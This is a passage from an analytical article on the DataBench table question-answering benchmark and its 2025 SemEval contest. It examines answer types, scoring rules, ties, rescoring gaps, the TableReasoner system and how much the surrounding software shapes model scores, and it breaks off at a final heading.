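- **Ties.** Who paid the three highest fares? Elsa and Ana come first, but Carla and Dev paid the same. By default, `nlargest(3, "Fare")` keeps Carla because her row comes first. With the option `keep="all"` it returns four people.
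- **Duplicates.** What fares did passengers under 30 pay? Ben and Finn both paid 10.20, so the answer could be one fare or two. For the three lowest fares, the answer is 10.20, 10.20 and 30.25 if repeats count, and 10.20, 30.25 and 80.00 if they don't.
- **Cut-offs.** Carla is exactly 30. "Under 30" leaves her out and "30 or under" includes her, and a program that confuses `<` with `<=` gets the whole list wrong.

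Ties can spoil a single category as well. Each class has two passengers, so the question of which class has the most has no single answer. But a ranked list has a boundary where ties can matter even when the first place is clear. Bujnowski and colleagues found DataBench questions with several equally correct answers, and the answer key stores only one. (How much the scorer forgives, in the order of a list for example, is a matter for the marking rules.)

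Xiong and colleagues say lists of categories are difficult because the model must understand what the user wants, remove duplicates and relate several columns to one another. That fits the larger models but can't fully explain the results of the smallest ones. In the tests by Gude and colleagues on full tables, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored between 67% and 75% on booleans, categories and numbers, but only 3.12% on each type of list, or two questions out of 64. Mistral 7B, a model of about the same size that did worse on the other types, got more than a third of the lists right. A model that can usually find one value in a table shouldn't fail almost every time it needs several. Qwen's code more likely kept returning lists in a form that the scorer couldn't read, perhaps because of a missing `.to_list()`.

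Complicated columns can lower scores further. Gude and colleagues' system scored nearly 20 points lower on the contest questions than on the original ones, and they suspect the contest's more complicated columns were the cause. One cell, "Education; Social Protection; Agriculture, Fishing and Forestry", contains three labels separated by semicolons, but a program that splits it at the comma produces two wrong pieces. A system can get questions about such a column wrong whatever type of answer they require, so the problem comes from the column type, even though it also affects list scores.

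The best systems no longer score much lower on lists than on other answer types. An untuned version of Xiong and colleagues' system scored 86.11% on lists of categories and 86.54% on numbers.

### Working out which type the question wants

Contest systems had to infer the answer type from the question, without the hint that the 2024 prompts gave. This is usually easy. A "How many" question has a numeric answer, and one that begins with "Is" or "Did" has a boolean answer. But the answer to "Which passengers paid the highest fare?" could be a category or a list with one member, because "passengers" is plural and only one passenger in the table, Elsa, paid that fare. Similarly, if a table records ticket classes as 1, 2 and 3, a class could be a number or a category.

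Bujnowski and colleagues trained a small language model, ALBERT, to predict the answer type from the wording of the question. It was right about 96% of the time on the training questions, compared with 86% for the much larger Llama 3.3, but the comparison favors ALBERT because it had already seen those questions. When the two models disagreed, a third, Qwen 2.5, broke the tie, which raised accuracy to 98.28%.

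The team then measured how much the prediction helped by adding components one at a time to a system built on Qwen 2.5. Including the predicted type raised accuracy by 3.3 points when the model wrote pandas code and by 6.9 points when it wrote SQL, or about 17 and 36 more correct answers out of 522. The exact gains depend on the order of the additions, because later components can only correct the mistakes that remain. SQL may have gained more because a query always returns rows and columns, which the system must turn into a single value or a list. SQLite, one of the two database programs the team used, also has no separate boolean type and returns true as 1.

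Other teams dealt with the same problem at different stages. Gao, Chen and Su (2025), in *I2R-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 8*, had their model identify the answer type before writing any code. Their full method beat a single prompt by 7.3%, but it also included examples and error correction, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of identifying the type. Xiong and colleagues left the type to a final step, in which a model uses the question and the result to put the answer into one of the permitted forms.

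Several points of a contest score can therefore depend on a skill that matters much less in an office. A manager who asks whether any passengers were under 30 would accept "Yes, Ben and Finn" and probably prefer it to "true". The skill matters when another program uses the answer, for example to fill a cell in a report, but then the developer normally knows the required type and can specify it.

### One column or several

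The number of columns a question needs is a separate measure of difficulty, and in 2024 it made a considerable difference. These are ChatGPT's results on the twenty-row tables:

| Method | Accuracy, one column | Accuracy, several columns | Format errors, one column | Format errors, several columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, given column names | 67.0% | 57.4% | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Code, given column names and data types | 62.9% | 45.4% | 13.2% | 29.5% |
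| In-prompt reading | 40.3% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

A format error means that the code didn't run or the reply didn't follow the required structure. Osés Grijalba and colleagues suggest that combining columns takes more advanced reasoning. That is plausible for in-prompt reading, because accuracy falls by almost half while format errors barely change. In the second row, however, accuracy drops by 17.5 points and format errors rise by 16.3, so most of the drop could come from code that didn't run.

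The effect of the number of columns is also hard to separate from the effect of answer type. In the passenger examples, only the question about the lowest fare needs a single column, and its answer is a number, the type that ChatGPT's code handled best. If single-column questions in DataBench tend to ask for numbers, part of the gap between single-column and multi-column questions comes from the answer type. The researchers don't break the results down by both column count and answer type. The gap also varied by subject. With the first kind of code prompt, ChatGPT scored 84.1% on single-column questions about sports and entertainment and 56.2% on multi-column ones, but on health tables it did slightly better on multi-column questions (74.6% against 70.4%).

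The contest overview doesn't report accuracy by number of columns, but two teams tested whether picking out the relevant columns first helps. Doing so gave Gude and colleagues' best model about 3 more points on full tables and 2 on twenty-row tables. In Bujnowski and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 found all the necessary columns for about 95% of the questions. Passing only those columns to the main model slightly improved its pandas code but made its SQL worse.

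## How an answer is marked right or wrong

A correct answer earns a point only if a program can match it to the gold answer. DataBench's scorer is databench_eval, an open Python package that the organisers released at the start of the contest. For each question, it takes the response, the gold answer and the answer type, and returns true or false. According to the package's documentation, reproduced on Socket's *databench eval* page, the function `default_compare` marks contest entries.

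### The rules and some hard cases

Models' answers rarely follow a predictable format, so Osés Grijalba and colleagues relaxed the conditions for a match in their 2024 experiments. For booleans, "true,", "True." and "Yes" all matched a gold answer of true. Lists matched if they had the same members in any order. For the contest, Osés Grijalba and colleagues describe a scorer that trims extra spaces and ignores numerical differences smaller than the second decimal place. They mention no further leniency for categories, so "first class" would presumably fail if the cell contains "first". They don't mention list order either, but the documentation's example of a strict comparison sorts both lists first, so order probably didn't count in the contest.

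The number rule's wording can be read in two ways. The program could round the response *a* and the gold answer *g* to two decimals and check that they are equal, or it could check that |*a* − *g*| < 0.01. The two methods usually agree, but if the gold answer is 0.127, a response of 0.12 passes the second check and fails the first, because 0.127 rounds to 0.13. Rounding can also reject much smaller differences, such as 0.1249 against 0.1251, which round to 0.12 and 0.13.

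Both calculations give the same result for each case below. Three of the cases use the six-passenger table from the previous section. A false pass is a wrong response that gets a point, and a false failure is a correct response that doesn't.

| Question | Gold answer | Response | Mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the oldest passenger in first class? | true | Yes | right | fair |
| What share of customers left? | 0.127 | 12.7% | wrong | false failure |
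| What share of parcels went missing? | 0.004 | 0 | right | false pass |
| What is the average salary? | 52,314.27 | 52,314 | wrong | false failure, for most purposes |
| Who paid the three highest fares? | Elsa, Ana, Carla | Elsa, Ana, Dev | wrong | false failure |
| Rank the classes by average fare, highest first. | first, second, third | third, second, first | right | false pass |

The percentage fails whether the program drops the percent sign and reads 12.7 or can't read the response at all. It would pass only if the program divided by 100, a step that appears in neither description of the scorer. Numbers written as words can cause a similar problem. One contest question asks how many suns are in the title of a novel by Hosseini. The novel is *A Thousand Splendid Suns*, and the answer has to be a number, so a system that copies "Thousand" from the cell gets no point. Bujnowski and colleagues,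 the Samsung team, list this among the 21 questions that none of their models with over 80% accuracy got right.

A fixed two-decimal rule is too lenient for small numbers and too strict for large ones. In the missing-parcels example, the gold answer is 0.004, so a system gets the point even if it reports no missing parcels or a quarter of the true rate. In the salary example, a response that is off by 27 cents gets nothing. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark for the analysis of biological data, lets question writers choose the tolerance for each question. An absolute tolerance accepts a response if |*a* − *g*| ≤ ε, and a relative one if |*a* − *g*| / |*g*| ≤ ε. In one example, the gold answer is a count of 1,374,915 cells, and a response may be off by 50 because reasonable people could filter the data in slightly different ways.

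A relative tolerance of 1% would reject an answer of zero missing parcels and accept the rounded salary. But it would also let a system miscount the 713,107 San Francisco police reports by about 7,000. DataBench's rule works well for counts, because only an exact count is correct. For shares and averages, the tolerance has to depend on the question, which means more work for whoever writes the question.

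Ties are a problem in the contest questions. One asks for the five basketball players with the fewest games played, but Bujnowski and colleagues found 26 players with just one game, which allows 65,780 equally correct answers. Another asks for five lifters from a weight class that has ten, which allows 252. With a single stored answer, a system gets the point only if it happens to break the tie the same way as the person who made the answer key. A program that keeps the first five rows in file order probably has the best chance of matching, but that doesn't make it better at reading tables.

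*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long data-analysis tasks, partly addresses this. If a question asks for a ranking, its marking rules require the right order but allow tied items to appear in any order. That would correct the false pass for the reversed ranking of classes. It wouldn't help Dev, because the rule covers the order of tied items and not which of them are included in the answer. For that, the answer key would have to list everyone who tied, and the scorer would have to accept any valid selection.

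### What a change of scorer was worth

The organisers changed the scorer several times after feedback from participants, so some teams' papers give scores that differ from the official ranking. The next table converts each percentage into the number of correct answers out of 522.

| Team's paper and setting | Score in paper | Rescored with updated scorer | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bujnowski and colleagues, full tables | 86.21% (450) | 87.36% (456) | 89.66% (468) |
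| Bujnowski and colleagues, twenty rows | 85.63% (447) | 86.59% (452) | 86.59% (452) |
| Xiong and colleagues, full tables | 93.87% (490) | not given | 95.02% (496) |
| Xiong and colleagues, twenty rows | 91.76% (479) | not given | 92.91% (485) |
| Site and colleagues, full tables | 84.09% (439) | not given | 84.10% (439) |
| Site and colleagues, twenty rows | 85.05% (444) | not given | 85.06% (444) |

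The updated scorer explains the Samsung team's whole gap on twenty-row tables, but only six of the 18 questions on full tables. The other 12 are hard to explain. Teams could submit three times, so the official score might belong to another submission, but Bujnowski and colleagues describe the system that scored 86.21% as the one they entered. A further change to the scorer could explain the 12 only if it changed the team's full-table score without changing its twenty-row score.

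The organisers may also have added points by hand. Osés Grijalba and colleagues write that they manually checked the top ten results in each category so that small formatting mistakes wouldn't count against a team. They report that this resulted "only in very small changes" and didn't affect the rankings. Twelve questions would be a larger change, since without them, and with every other score as published, the Samsung team would have come fifth instead of third. So either hand marking doesn't explain the twelve questions, or the teams around Samsung gained about as much.

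The official scores of the winners, Xiong and colleagues, are six questions higher than the ones in their paper, in both settings. They don't explain the gap, but the old scorer is a plausible cause. Bujnowski and colleagues rescored 16 systems on the full tables, with original accuracies from 73% to 86%. Fourteen gained six questions, one gained five and one gained seven, so the old scorer seems to have rejected correct responses to the same few questions, whichever system gave them. Xiong and colleagues' system takes a majority vote over answers that vary from run to run, so a rerun could also have changed the score, though a difference of six questions in both settings would be a coincidence. Site and colleagues' scores match the official ones, apart from rounding, so not every team's paper has this problem.

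Six questions are worth 1.15 percentage points. The ranking stays the same if every team gains the same six, but the gains in the Samsung tests differed by up to two questions. On full tables, the teams in second, third and fourth place had 469, 468 and 467 correct answers. A revision of that size could therefore reorder those teams, but it couldn't have displaced the winners, Xiong and colleagues, who finished 27 questions ahead.

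Teams outside the top ten didn't get a manual check, and some of their scores look like clerical errors. The team Core Intelligence - Accuris scored 87.16% on full tables but 9.77% on twenty-row tables, compared with 27% for the organisers' deliberately simple baseline. A system that good on full tables is unlikely to have failed on almost all the short ones. Contest entries were text files with one answer per line, so a stray line break would have shifted every later answer to the wrong question. It is unknown whether that happened here, but a low score in the ranking doesn't always mean the system was weak.

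### Answers in the wrong form

In the 2024 experiments, Osés Grijalba and colleagues gave a score of zero to unreadable replies and code that didn't run. They also counted these format errors separately from accuracy, which shows how often a model failed to give any answer.

The difference can be large. The researchers asked Llama 2, an open-weight model, for its answers first in plain text and then in JSON. These are the results of its 7-billion-parameter version on questions with a number as the answer:

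| Required form | Marked right | Format errors | Right among usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 5.0% | 70.0% | 16.7% |
| JSON | 10.5% | 14.8% | 12.3% |

The last column shows the percentage of replies without a format error that were correct. Asking for JSON raised the score from 5.0% to 10.5%, but the model's usable replies were slightly less accurate than before, perhaps because the plain-text replies that could be parsed were mostly to easy questions. Someone who saw only the higher score might conclude that the model had become better at arithmetic.

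A developer can often fix a format error with a better parser or a second attempt, but a wrong number in the right format may go unnoticed. According to the scorer's documentation, format matters less in a chatbot than in an automated system, because chatbot users can understand almost any form.

The contest ranking gives only accuracy, so for most teams readers can't separate programs that failed to run from programs that returned an answer the scorer rejected. Site and colleagues counted the failures for DeepSeek-R1, the model behind their official scores, and found that seven of its programs still didn't run on the test set after up to two repair attempts. If that count refers to the full tables, where the model got 83 questions wrong, more than 90% of those errors came from programs that ran but returned a rejected answer.

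One of the largest gains in the Samsung paper came when Bujnowski and colleagues added a few sentences to a simple prompt, which raised the accuracy of their pandas code from 47.70% to 67.82%, or by 105 questions. The longer prompt told the model to watch for units and currencies, and never to return a whole table, a dictionary or a series (the pandas name for a column of values). Their longer SQL prompt gave the same advice about units and currencies but none about the format of the answer, and it gained only eight questions. Most of the pandas improvement therefore probably came from returning the right value in the right format. A person looking at the output might have accepted many of the answers marked wrong under the simple prompt.

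### Exact match, word overlap and model judges

Other benchmarks mark answers differently, and each method has its own bias. The simplest is exact match, which requires the response and the gold answer to be identical. It always rejects a reversed ranking, or a zero when the gold answer is 0.004. But in its strictest form it also rejects "Yes" when the gold answer is "true" and 10.20 when it is 10.2, so it favours systems tuned to the benchmark's format.

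TableBench, a benchmark with questions from 18 fields, includes analysis tasks for which exact match is too strict. *Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* (2026) lists the marking rules it adopted from TableBench. Fact-checking answers must match exactly, answers about correlations, forecasts and statistics may be off by up to 10%, and the remaining data-analysis tasks are scored with ROUGE-L. A 10% margin is reasonable for a forecast, but for a count of the 2,668 billionaires on the Forbes list, it would accept any answer from 2,402 to 2,934.

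ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. If the longest shared sequence has *L* words, the response has *n* and the reference answer has *m*, then precision is *L*/*n*, recall is *L*/*m*, and the usual score is their harmonic mean, 2*L*/(*n* + *m*). Suppose the reference is "The average fare in first class was 87.50". A response that repeats the sentence but ends in 30.25 is wrong, yet it shares seven of eight words and scores 0.875. The bare response "87.50" is correct and scores 2/9, or 0.22. This is nearly the opposite of what a user wants from a table question, where only the number matters. ROUGE-L is less misleading when the response and the reference are both a single word, but then it adds nothing to exact match.

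Many researchers now ask a language model to compare the response with the gold answer. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) used this method instead of ROUGE-L for TableBench. It also left out the forecasting and chart questions because they have no explicit gold answers. Its TableBench scores therefore aren't comparable with those from papers that kept the original rules, even for the same model.

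A judge can treat 12.7% and 0.127 as the same share, and accept "Yes, Ben and Finn" as an answer to a yes-or-no question. The evidence that judges mark table answers reliably is encouraging but limited. *TableEval* (2025) compared a judge based on GPT-4o with human markers and found high correlations for all six types of task, from looking up a value to conversations with several turns. But a high correlation doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a judge that gave every system five points too many would still correlate perfectly with the human scores. In a contest where one question separates second place from third, the rate at which the judge and a person disagree about individual answers is more useful. A judge that was wrong 2% of the time would mismark about ten of the 522 questions.

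*DABstep* (2025), a benchmark for multi-step data analysis, scores answers mainly with fixed rules. Its program ignores currency symbols and thousands separators, splits lists at commas or semicolons, and ignores their order unless the task requires it. Two people independently marked 75 answers, and the program agreed with them on all 75. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. Even so, the result suggests that short factual answers don't need a model judge if the rules are good enough. The rules can still mishandle some answers, such as labels that contain commas.

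Rules and judges are also becoming harder to tell apart. *LongDS-Bench* requires the marker to ignore wording, punctuation and extra explanation, which takes a person or a language model. Its rules are strict about values, however, so 22245 matches 22245.00, but 0.12 doesn't match 0.125 unless the answer key states a tolerance. Such instructions remove some of a judge's freedom to be generous, but the judge may not follow them. A judge's marks can also change when its developer updates the underlying model, which isn't a problem with a fixed program.

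### Right answers from the wrong columns

All these methods compare one final answer with another, so they can't show how a system reached its answer. The 2024 experiments do give some information about this, because ChatGPT had to name the columns it used when the table was in its prompt.

| Prompt | Questions with wrong columns | Accuracy on those | Accuracy with right columns |
|---|---|---|---|
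| Answer and columns | 31.6% | 31.9% | 37.9% |
| Answer, columns and explanation | 34.9% | 35.0% | 37.4% |

Naming the right columns made surprisingly little difference to whether ChatGPT answered correctly. Because its overall accuracy was only about 33%, answers for which it named the wrong columns made up a large share of its correct answers, 31% with one prompt and 37% with the other. Osés Grijalba and colleagues connect this with language models' tendency to hallucinate and leave a fuller explanation to later work.

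Lucky guesses on true-or-false questions must account for some, but not all, of these answers. To reach 31.9% by guessing at random on boolean questions alone, about 64% of the wrong-column questions would have to be boolean. Those questions would make up 20.2% of the benchmark, but only 20% of it is boolean. Lucky guesses on category questions with few possible labels could account for some more.

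Another explanation is that the model's columns weren't wrong, since several columns can lead to the same answer. For example, a system could find the richest person on the Forbes list by looking for either the highest wealth or the first rank. Bujnowski and colleagues note that some DataBench questions may have more than one valid choice of columns, which made it hard for them to measure how well their models picked columns. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) describes a similar issue in a company's internal test of 133 questions, written by experts on its own products. The test included several gold answers where necessary, for instance when two tables or columns were equivalent, and 60% of the questions had more than one valid response.

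Mistakes in DataBench's column labels, such as the missing class column in the sample question about the oldest passenger, could also have made a correct list of columns count as wrong. And the model may have misreported the columns it used.

The totals don't show how far each explanation applies, and the difference matters in practice. In the six-passenger table, the oldest passenger is Ana, who travelled first class. A program that mistakenly looked for the highest fare would find Elsa, who also travelled first class, and its answer would be marked right. If a 70-year-old with a cheap third-class ticket were added to the table, the same program would still return "first", now wrongly.

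## Reading the table or writing code: what a score is a score of

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 17.24% on the 522 full-table contest questions when it read the tables in its prompt, 69.15% when it wrote code, and 81.61% inside TableReasoner, Xiong and colleagues' contest-winning system. The model was the same each time, but the software around it differed, including how much of the table the model received and whether a computer ran its programs. A score therefore measures the model and the system together, although people often attribute it to the model alone.

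### One model, several scores

Xiong and colleagues at TeleAI, China Telecom's AI institute, made the same comparison with larger models, all of them open-weight except GPT-4o.

| Model | In-prompt reading | Code generation | Inside TableReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.24% | 69.15% | 81.61% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.12% | 77.39% | 89.85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.95% | 81.03% | 87.55% |
| Mistral-Large | 34.48% | 85.63% | 90.23% |
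| GPT-4o | 41.57% | 85.44% | not tested |

Switching from reading the table to writing code changed scores far more than switching models did. With code, Qwen2.5-7B answered 142 more questions correctly than the best reader, Qwen2.5-72B, a model about ten times its size. This is partly because the researchers had to truncate tables too long for the prompt, but the small model also did much better with code on the twenty-row tables (69.92%, against 27.78% when reading). Its reading score is even weaker than it looks, since 54 of its 90 correct answers were to true-or-false questions, and random guessing would have got about 64 such questions right.

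The ranking of the models also depends on the method. Mistral-Large came fourth of five at reading the table and first at writing code. Qwen2.5-72B beat Qwen2.5-32B with both simple methods, but inside TableReasoner the smaller model got 12 more questions right, perhaps because the team had developed its prompts with that model.

Similar systems can also get very different results from the same model. Two other teams had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write pandas code and repair its own failed programs. Their scores were close on the 320 development questions, at 85.00% for Gude and colleagues and 87.18% for Site and colleagues. On the full-table contest questions, Gude and colleagues had an official score of 67.62%, while Site and colleagues measured 83.90%. Site and colleagues included sample values from every column in their prompts, which showed when a cell held a dictionary or a list without brackets.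 Gude and colleagues had compressed the model to fit their hardware. Neither team tested which difference explained the gap.

An elaborate system can do worse than a simple one. *Agentic LLMs for Question Answering over Tabular Data* (Tyagi, Gupta and Bouri, 2025) describes a five-stage system using GPT-4o that scored 70.50%, or 78 fewer correct answers than the same model got when Xiong and colleagues had it write Python. The system picks two worked examples that resemble the question, then has the model write an SQL query. The query mainly fetches relevant rows, and a second prompt has the model work out the answer from them. The model therefore does much of the counting and adding itself, which is the weakness of in-prompt reading. Tyagi and colleagues report trouble with questions that involve ranking, aggregation and filtering. The two tests also used different prompts and possibly different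 scorer versions, but a scorer change would account for only about six of the 78 questions.

Using more models doesn't guarantee a better result either. Evkarpidi and Tutubalina had Codestral and Qwen Coder write Python and SQL, MiniMax-01 read the table directly, and Llama 3.3 choose among the answers. Their official score was 80.08%, four points below that of Site and colleagues, who used one model at a time.

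### How TableReasoner answers a question

Suppose someone asks how many copies of books by Mr Harari a shop has in stock. TableReasoner would go through these steps:

1. A Python program reads the file and summarises each column. For numbers it records the minimum, maximum, mean and median, and for categories the distinct values and the most common ones. It adds a few random rows. A language model then writes a description of the table and of every column. In the college-admissions table, for instance, the description expands "SOP" to "Statement of Purpose".
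2. The model splits the question into smaller ones and names the columns that each needs. Here it would look for the author first and then add up the stock.
3. The model picks out "Mr Harari" as a name and suggests the author column. A program compares the name with every value in that column and keeps the close matches, from which the model chooses "Yuval Noah Harari".
4. The system drops the unneeded columns from the table schema and adds the matched name.
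5. The model splits the question again, this time with the shorter schema, and writes a Python program.
6. A computer runs the program.
7. The model looks at the result and decides whether it answers the question. If it doesn't, the model rewrites the question more clearly and the process repeats, for up to five rounds.
8. A last prompt has the model put the answer into one of the permitted forms.

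The matching in step 3 uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that two strings share in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Mr Harari" has nine characters, counting the space. Seven of them, the space and "Harari", occur in order in "Yuval Noah Harari". The program keeps this match because the overlap is 7/9, or 0.78, which is above the threshold of 0.6. The same rule would match "Japan" to "japan", with an overlap of 4/5.

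The rule would not match "female" to the "F" in the Forbes list, where the overlap is at most 1/6. The model needs the list of distinct values from step 1 for that case. The rule also helps little in columns of long text, because a hotel review of several hundred words contains the letters of almost any short name in the right order.

The schema makes large tables manageable because its length depends on the number of columns. The contest's coffee-shop table has about 2.5 million cells, but its schema describes only 17 columns. The supermarket catalogue has 204 columns, so dropping most of them in step 4 shortens the prompt considerably.

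### Which parts earn the points

Xiong and colleagues removed some parts of the Qwen2.5-32B version of TableReasoner to find out what each contributes. The bottom row shows the result for the same model writing code without TableReasoner.

| Version | Accuracy, full tables | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete TableReasoner | 89.85% | 469 |
| Without the second splitting of the question | 88.51% | 462 |
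| Without matching columns and names | 87.55% | 457 |
| Without the schema or the matching | 84.48% | 441 |
| Code generation alone | 77.39% | 404 |

Together, the schema and the matching added 28 correct answers on full tables, but only ten on twenty-row tables. The second splitting added seven. If these effects are additive, they account for 35 of the 65 questions by which TableReasoner beats plain code. The other 30 must come from parts the team didn't remove, such as the repeated rounds and the worked examples in the prompts, or from how the parts work together. Copying only the schema would probably give much less than the full benefit.

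The team's best version used Mistral-Large to write the code and Qwen2.5-32B for everything else. It scored 90.61% at first. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, raised this to 92.53% (ten more questions), and a majority vote over five runs raised it to 93.87% (another seven). The official score was 95.02%. According to Osés Grijalba and colleagues, the winners said on their entry form that they had used Qwen2.5-72B, not the 32B model, for the other parts. The entry may therefore have been a slightly different system from the best version in the paper, which is another possible reason their scores differ.

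To prepare the training examples, the team ran several models five times on the original DataBench questions and kept only the reasoning that led to the gold answer. People added hints for questions that no model had answered correctly and removed the ambiguous ones, leaving a final set of 1,184 examples. This training can teach a model to analyse tables, but it can also teach the conventions of one benchmark, such as when its question writers expect duplicates in a list. The paper doesn't separate these two effects. A company would need its own questions and checked answers to get a similar gain on its own tables.

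The small gain from voting says something about the remaining errors. If the fine-tuned system had been equally likely to slip on any question, and its slips had been independent from run to run, a majority of five would have been right more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 93.87%, so most errors must have recurred on the same questions. Voting removes occasional slips, but if the system misreads a question the same way every time, the wrong answer wins the vote. (A wrong gold answer would have the same effect.)

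Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated model calls are slow, and voting multiplies the number of calls by five. Accuracy scores don't measure the time this takes.

### What error repair can and can't fix

Site and colleagues, whose system sends crashed programs back to the model for repair, counted the failures on the test set. The last column gives the number of questions each model got wrong on the full tables:

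| Model | Failed at first | Failed after repair | Failed after a further attempt | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 9 | 5 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25 | 8 | 5 | 84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16 | 10 | 9 | 88 |

Repair cut DeepSeek-V3's failures from 18 to nine. Even if all nine repaired programs gave the right answer, that would add only 1.7 points to its score. Assuming the counts refer to the full tables, better repair could correct at most the nine remaining failures among its 80 wrong answers.

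Most of the crashes were runtime errors, such as a program trying to read a column that doesn't exist. These are comparatively easy to fix because the error message usually points to the fault. DeepSeek-R1 also failed four times by repeating nearly the same text until it reached its output limit.

Only a crash triggers a repair, and the repair can hide a problem. For example, the "Parent" column in the contest's advertising table mixes numbers with codes such as SPSHQ5. Suppose a model has to count the different parents and writes `df["Parent"].astype(int).nunique()`. The program crashes because SPSHQ5 isn't a whole number. An obvious repair is `pd.to_numeric(df["Parent"], errors="coerce").nunique()`, which treats every such code as a missing value. The program then runs but returns too low a count.

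A check on the result is more likely to catch this kind of mistake. In step 7 of TableReasoner, the model could flag a result that implies there are no women in a list of 2,668 billionaires, but it is much less likely to flag a count that is wrong by three. The final check by Tyagi and colleagues is weaker still because it deliberately tests only whether an answer has a valid form and is relevant to the question.

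How much repair helps depends on how often the first program crashes. Gude and colleagues added repair and fuller column descriptions to their system at the same time, and accuracy on the full development tables rose from 77.50% to 85.00%, a gain of 24 questions. On the twenty-row versions, the gain was only four questions. The team didn't test repair separately, so the descriptions may account for much of the improvement.

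### From the 2024 pilot to the 2025 contest

Osés Grijalba and colleagues ran the first experiments on the twenty-row tables. ChatGPT scored 63.0% by writing code and 33.4% by reading the tables. The best open-weight result was 33.1%, from the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama. The researchers saw a gap between open and closed models, but they ran the open ones in compressed form on a laptop, so they were also comparing small models with a much larger one.

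A year later, the winning system scored 95.02% on the full tables. AILS-NTUA came second with 89.85%, using a fairly simple method in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote code after seeing a few worked examples. Bujnowski and colleagues combined several open-weight models and came third with 89.66%. The organisers' baseline, a compressed three-billion-parameter model that can run on an ordinary computer, scored 26.00%.

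The ranking has 52 entries, because some teams entered more than one system. They divide as follows:

| Models used | Entries | Best score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 15 | 89.85% | 79.5% |
| Open-weight, 9 billion parameters or more | 28 | 95.02% | 79.6% |
| Open-weight, under 9 billion | 9 | 76.63% | 43.1% |

Large open-weight models did about as well as proprietary ones. The medians are weak evidence about the models because the teams used very different systems, but Xiong and colleagues also found little difference when they used the same code-writing method with both kinds of model. Mistral-Large got one more question right than GPT-4o. The winning system was ranked as open, but the proprietary GPT-4o was one of the models that produced its training examples.

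Large models did outperform small ones, but the ranking exaggerates the gap. Five of the nine small entries scored below 50%, and four of those scored below the baseline, which suggests faulty software more than weak models. TableReasoner scored 81.61% with Qwen2.5-7B, five points above the best official score in the small category, ScottyPoseidon's 76.63%. That official score may not belong to a small model. ScottyPoseidon used a compressed copy of Microsoft's phi-4, which the organisers list at 8.48 billion parameters. Microsoft released phi-4 as a 14-billion-parameter model, and the lower figure probably reflects how the compressed file stores its values. If so, the best small entry was Dataground's, with 68.97%.

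The questions and table sizes changed between the 63% and 95% scores, so the rise can't be attributed to a year's progress alone. Osés Grijalba and colleagues judged the contest questions to be about as hard as the development ones because their baseline scored similarly on both (28.05% and 26.00%). But a baseline that fails about three quarters of the questions is a poor test of whether two sets are equally hard. Three of the four models that Site and colleagues tested did three to four points worse on the contest's full tables than on the development ones, and the system by Gude and colleagues did about 17 points worse.

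### Can a model do this out of the box?

Osés Grijalba and colleagues conclude that "out of the box models cannot solve the task" and that the task needs specialised systems trained on this kind of data. But GPT-4o scored 85.44% with plain code generation, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The same score earned twelfth place in the official ranking, ahead of about three quarters of the entries, most of which used specially built systems.

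Plain code generation needs a little more than the model itself, since a computer has to run the program, and Xiong and colleagues used an extra prompt to put the result into the required format. But neither step involves training on tables, and many chatbots can now run code without special set-up. The organisers are right if "out of the box" means that the model has to read the table and answer directly, since GPT-4o scored only 41.57% that way.

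The claim that systems need training on the task is weaker. Training added about two percentage points to the winners' score. Without fine-tuning, TableReasoner scored 90.61%, which would have placed second, and the actual runner-up relied on worked examples in the prompt.

Whether 85% counts as solving the task depends on the use. GPT-4o with code still got 76 of the 522 questions wrong, or about one in seven. At that error rate, it can help an analyst who checks the results, but it is not safe to use for filling in a financial report.

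### Scores in 2026

There don't appear to be published scores on the 522 contest questions for the leading models of 2026. In the most recent result on DataBench's tables, Picariello and colleagues raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score from 70% to 85%. Most of their questions came from the original tables, so the 70% isn't evidence that this model is worse than GPT-4o was in 2025. But the rise shows that the choice of system could still change a model's score by 15 points.

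Hex, a company that makes data-analysis software, published a different benchmark, also called DataBench, in August 2026. It has 100 tasks set in a fictional business, and its scores can't be compared with the ones here. In Hex's tests, scores also depended on a model's effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before answering. Every model except Claude Fable 5 did worse with more effort.

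Other benchmarks show that the system still makes a large difference to current models' scores. *SleuthBench* (2026) gave six models 140 questions about tabular data, first with Python alone and then with Python and an added analysis tool. Average accuracy rose from 64.6% to 76.7%. Almost all of the gain came from questions about how much each column contributes to a result, where accuracy rose from 41.9% to 68.0%. Accuracy on questions about data quality hardly changed. The tool also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol led GPT-5.6 Terra by ten points with Python alone, but trailed it by two points, or three questions, with the tool.

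TableReasoner narrowed the gap between strong and weak models, but not every system does. *SynthCorp* (2026) tested three models on 256 tasks with company data, in four set-ups that ranged from a single prompt to an agent, a system in which the model chooses its own next steps. Anthropic's Opus beat the open-weight models DeepSeek and Gemma in all four, and its lead was larger with the agents. The paper's explanation is that stronger models are better at planning searches and recovering from failed queries. TableReasoner makes most of the plan in advance, which may be why it helped weaker models more.

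The choice between reading and code also still matters. *TableRoute* (2026) describes a system that picks a method for each question. On long Wikipedia tables, with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, it beat the best alternative by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Both models are old, and the gain is small compared with the gap between reading and code on DataBench's full tables.

### What to conclude from one score

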